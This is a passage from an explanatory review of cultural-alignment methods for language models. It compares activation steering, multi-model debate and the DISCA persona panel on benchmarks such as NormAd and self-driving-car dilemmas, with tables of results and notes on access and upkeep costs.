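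General ability declined in most cases. On a test of general knowledge, Gemma's score fell from 60.8% to 53.0% with one version of the combined method, and Qwen's fell from 73.4% to 70.4%. The prompt caused much of Gemma's loss, since the country profile alone lowered its score to 56.2%. Llama's score rose from 58.5% to 59.8% with the profile alone but fell to 56.1% with steering alone.

### When the country is already in the question

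Steering adds less when the prompt already identifies the country. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 72B in a competition on everyday cultural knowledge. The multiple-choice questions named a place. One, for example, asked which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. The team also named the region in their prompt and added a vector for the region's language to the model.

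The entry scored 86.96% and came seventh out of 17, nearly ten points behind the winner. This ranking doesn't measure the effect of steering, because the team entered no unsteered version. In later comparisons, the vectors raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points for some combinations of language and region and lowered it for others. The average change for any setting was less than half a point.

Al Ghussin and colleagues also tested random vectors of the same kind, much like the placebo prompts in earlier experiments. The random vectors had effects close to zero, while the language vectors had larger effects in both directions. The language vectors therefore did more than disturb the model, but they did not reliably help. They came from translations of ordinary sentences, and countries with the same language sometimes shared a vector, as Mexico and Ecuador did, so the method could not separate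 them.

The best layer also changed with the task and the prompt. It was layer 2 or 3 for multiple-choice questions, depending on the prompt, and layer 7 or 8 for short answers. The competition entry used layer 26, which the team had chosen on different data. A developer would need test questions for each combination of task and prompt to avoid choosing a layer that makes the answers worse.

### Debate between models

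Other methods combine several answers without changing the models' internals. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* by Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), two small models judged the same NormAd story. Each commented on the other's decision, and both then decided again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, made the final decision based on their debate.

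The table shows accuracy on the etiquette stories. The first column is the average for seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the debate result is the average for all 21 pairs of those models.

| Method | Small models (%) | Gemma 2 27B alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 48.6 | 55.8 |
| Country and rule | 66.9 | 79.2 |
| Country and rule, with one reconsideration | 68.9 | 80.1 |
| Country and rule, with debate | 76.3 | not tested |

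Stating the rule helped about twice as much as the debate that followed. On average, the debate did worse than asking the judge directly with the same rule, even though it required six responses from the small models and sometimes another from the judge. Some pairs matched or slightly beat the judge, with a best score of 80.4%, but picking the best of many pairs after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is.

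The debate raised the share of stories on which both small models were right from 29.5% to 63.7%. Since the prompt already contained the rule, the models mostly improved at applying the norm, not at knowing it. The largest gains came on NormAd's troublesome neutral stories.

Ki and colleagues also examined fairness between regions. With only the country in the prompt, the average accuracy across cultural groups was 90.5% of the accuracy for English-speaking countries. Stating the norm again produced most of the improvement, raising this figure to 96.0%, and debate raised it to 97.2%.

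### A panel of personas

One model can also answer as several people from the same country. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a method called DISCA on this idea. They tested it on dilemmas about which of two groups a self-driving car should spare, using people's choices in 20 countries as the target.

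DISCA gives the model four persona prompts based on the World Values Survey: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, plus one describing the whole country. It measures how strongly the model favours each option under each persona, then moves the model's answer toward the average across personas. It then adds a small adjustment, which shrinks when two runs of the calculation give different results. Finally, it blends the result with a running average of its earlier decisions for that country.

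The reasoning behind this design is that a model should move less when the personas disagree. If Δ is the distance it ought to move, *τ*² the variance between *N* personas, and the personas' errors are independent, the best fraction of the suggested step is:

*γ* = Δ² / (Δ² + *τ*²/*N*)

With four personas and Δ = 1, the fraction is 0.8 when the variance is 1 and 0.5 when it is 4. DISCA can't calculate the fraction directly because Δ is unknown, so it uses the disagreement between runs instead.

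The next table gives the average distance between people's choices and those of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. All the dilemmas were in the country's own language.

| Method | Distance from people's choices |
|---|---|
| No country information | 0.454 |
| One prompt with a country profile | 0.452 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Average of six persona prompts | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

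DISCA did best, but simply averaging six persona prompts achieved about five sixths of its improvement. Those prompts used long descriptions; with one-sentence descriptions, the distance was 0.460, slightly worse than with no persona.

Removing the adjustment for disagreement, which gives the method its name, slightly improved the average result on all seven models in the study. The persona average and the running average produced most of the gain.

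Much of that gain may not be cultural either. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B the personas of a random other country, the distance rose only from 0.3561 to 0.3571, so the specifically cultural gain was 0.001 by the wrong-country test. For the 14B version, it was 0.018. Making the models less confident, without any personas, beat DISCA on four of the seven models, although the researchers had used people's answers to choose how much to reduce the confidence. Some of DISCA's gain may therefore come from reducing the models' confidence alone.

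As with steering, the panel helped most when the prompt left out the country. In a writing test with no country in the prompt, the panel raised the number of local people, places and things in Qwen 2.5 7B's chosen passages from 8 to 47. When the prompt named the country, the panel lowered the number from 245 to 189. On NormAd, DISCA raised the same model's accuracy from 55.4% to 57.6% when the prompt gave only the country, but lowered it from 74.8% to 70.8% when the prompt stated the rule.

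### Access, upkeep and inspection

Debate is the only one of these methods that works through an ordinary chat interface. DISCA needs the model's score for each possible answer, which many commercial services do not provide. It also took about 3.6 times as long as a single prompt. Steering and C-3PO both need direct access to the model. Li and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-3.5 only because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small or older models, and the largest current ones might respond differently.

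The data these methods need is also scarcest for the cultures where prompting works worst. The latest World Values Survey covers about 66 countries and territories. C-3PO needs the same questions in every language, and a steering vector can bring out only what the model has already learned. For a custom with almost no written record, a developer can ask someone who follows it and put the answer in the prompt. Fine-tuning could store the same answer in the weights, but a single sentence is rarely enough to train on. Even with 50 survey answers, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

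Fine-tuning and steering have the practical advantage of taking up no space in the prompt. A developer with thousands of norms can't include them all in every request, and retrieving only the relevant ones introduces other errors. But a fine-tuned model needs retraining when a norm changes, and a steering vector made for one model usually won't work in another.

Mistakes are also harder to find than they are in a prompt. An Indonesian colleague can read a prompt's line about presents and point out that her family handles them differently, but she can't read a vector of several thousand numbers or a change to a model's weights. The developer has to find the same mistake by testing the model's answers.
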